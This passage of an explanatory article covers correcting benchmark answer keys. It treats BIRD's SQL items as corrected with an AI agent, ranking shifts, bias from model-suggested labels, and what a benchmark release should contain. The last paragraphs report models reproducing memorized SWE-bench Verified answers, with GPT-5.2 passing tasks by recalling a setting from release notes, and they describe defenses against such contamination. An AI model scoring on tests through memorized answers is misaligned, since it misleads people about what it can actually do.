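1. An AI agent ran test queries on the database, wrote a report on each item and suggested a new reference query if it found an error.
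2. People with SQL expertise read the reports and corrected the questions, the background notes and the reference queries.
3. The agent reviewed the corrected items, and the people revised them again if necessary. They repeated this up to three times until they and the agent agreed.

The researchers corrected 48 of the 100 items. In one, the question was which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts eleven minutes before two minutes. The question also did not specify the year of the race or whether to give the driver's name or number. The researchers rewrote the question and the query, and added a fictitious driver with an eleven-minute lap to the database so that the old query would return the wrong driver.

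They then ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. Systems moved an average of five places in the ranking, and some moved nine.

| System | Rank, original items | Rank, corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

With only 100 items, chance affects the ranks. Jin and colleagues measured how much by comparing the ranking on the 100 original items with the ranking on the full development set. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

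r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The correlation was 0.85, but between the original and corrected versions of the 100 items it was 0.32. For 16 systems, these correlations correspond to typical differences in rank of about 2.5 and 5.4 places. Correcting the items therefore changed the order much more than sampling 100 items did, although a different sample would probably have produced a somewhat different order after correction.

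Some of the change in scores came from revisions to the questions and their background notes, not the answer key. CHESS gained 26 correct answers, 12 on items where only the reference query had changed and 14 on items where the researchers had also revised the question or its note. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. It had a net gain of three correct answers where only the query had changed and a net loss of seven where the question or note had changed too. Its fall may therefore reflect the new wording as much as the corrected answers.

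The correction process also lacked an independent check. People saw the agent's report and suggested query before they revised an item, and the agent then helped decide when the revision was finished, so the final agreement between the people and the agent is weak evidence of quality. The procedure also accepts items that the agent approves without requiring further review, although in another part of BIRD the agent found only 86% of the 161 errors that SQL experts had reported earlier. A blind audit of all 100 items by experts outside the project would show whether the new ranking is better than the old one.

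Corrections do not always change a ranking this much. Guo rescored 103 models on the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, accepting only the categories that ReImageNet's annotators had found. About 3.5% of all pairs of models changed order, and Guo reports that models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Each score was based on 4,767 pictures instead of 100 questions, and the pictures stayed the same.

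#### With and without the models that supplied suggestions

If annotators saw some models' answers, the revised labels may unfairly favour those models. Leaving them out and comparing the order of the remaining models under the original and revised labels shows whether the revision also reorders models that had no part in it. If the remaining models keep their order and only the models whose answers were shown rise in the full ranking, the team should investigate.

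The blind audit can show how much of a model's score increase comes from corrected labels. Suppose model A suggested labels to the annotators, and it scores 6 points higher on the audited items with the revised labels than with the original ones. If it scores only 3 points higher with the auditors' blind labels, about half of its gain probably comes from annotators accepting its wrong answers. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size in a small sample, so the comparison needs at least several hundred items.

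A team without blind labels can restore the original label wherever the revised label matches an answer that only A gave, and then rank the models again. If A's rank falls, its higher rank depended on labels that its own suggestions may have introduced, and people can check those items first. The same test applies to a system whose failures determined which items the team reviewed, as in Zhang's revision.

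### What a release should contain

A team can find some mistakes without annotators. It can submit the answer key to its own scoring program as if the key were a system's answers, and the program should mark every item correct. In the original MMLongBench-Doc, this would have exposed six questions that no system could get right because the scoring program could not read their reference answers. A search for duplicates would have found another question that appeared twice with contradictory answers.

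After these checks, a release should contain:

- **Both keys.** Each item needs a permanent identifier, its original and revised labels, and a note of whether the team kept, changed or removed it, or could not settle it.
- **Every annotator's answer.** This includes first answers that people later changed and answers such as "not sure". Code numbers can replace names.
- **The candidates shown and their sources.** The record should give the labels each annotator saw, their order, and the name and version of any model that suggested them.
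- **The adjudication notes.** Each note should explain the decision and point to the evidence, such as a page, a calculation or a rule in the guidelines.
- **Version numbers.** Every change to the labels, the items or the scoring rule needs a new one, with a list of what changed.
- **A way to report errors.** Users need to know where to send a report and what evidence to include.

Zhang's release of MMLongBench-Doc-V2 contains the original file, the corrected file and a record of every change. Most entries in the record quote the relevant page or show the arithmetic, so readers can check the reasoning. Thirteen entries from the first round lack a reason, and Zhang states this in the record instead of supplying one afterwards. Zhang also lists about 95 items where a capable system's answer differs from the answer key but nobody could prove the key wrong. Users can report an error by naming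 the item and the page that supports the correction.

Publishing each annotator's answers lets others use a different rule to combine them. OpenAI published the developers' ratings for all the SWE-bench tasks they screened, including the rejected ones, along with the rating instructions. Someone who thinks one developer's rating should not be enough to remove a task can require two and build a larger benchmark from the same ratings.

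They also let readers calculate agreement, provided that enough items have independent labels from more than one person. *LONGBANANA* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for a new image-generation benchmark. Annotators made 46,700 judgements of whether a picture met a requirement fully, partly or not at all, and 15% of these had two independent labels. The two labels matched in 89.4% of this sample. Weighted kappa, which treats a two-step difference as worse than a one-step difference, was 0.83.

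When a team cannot settle an item, explaining what is missing is more useful than deleting the item or guessing at an answer. For each of their 689 uncertain items, Zhai and colleagues record why they could not settle it and what kind of expert might.

Without a version number, readers may compare scores from different sets of items. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on the 484 tasks that work on its own computers, while other published scores may cover all 500. The preprint by Phan and colleagues had reached its tenth version by February 2026, but a paper's version number does not identify the data. A score needs to be reported with the version of the questions and answers that the model received.

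Publishing all this makes it easier for models to learn the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's reference repairs or details of its task descriptions. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the program's release notes.

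OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with a password and adding marker strings that help developers exclude the benchmarks from training data. A team can also publish the full records for most items and keep a random portion private, letting outside auditors examine it on request. If a model does much better on the published items than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published answers.
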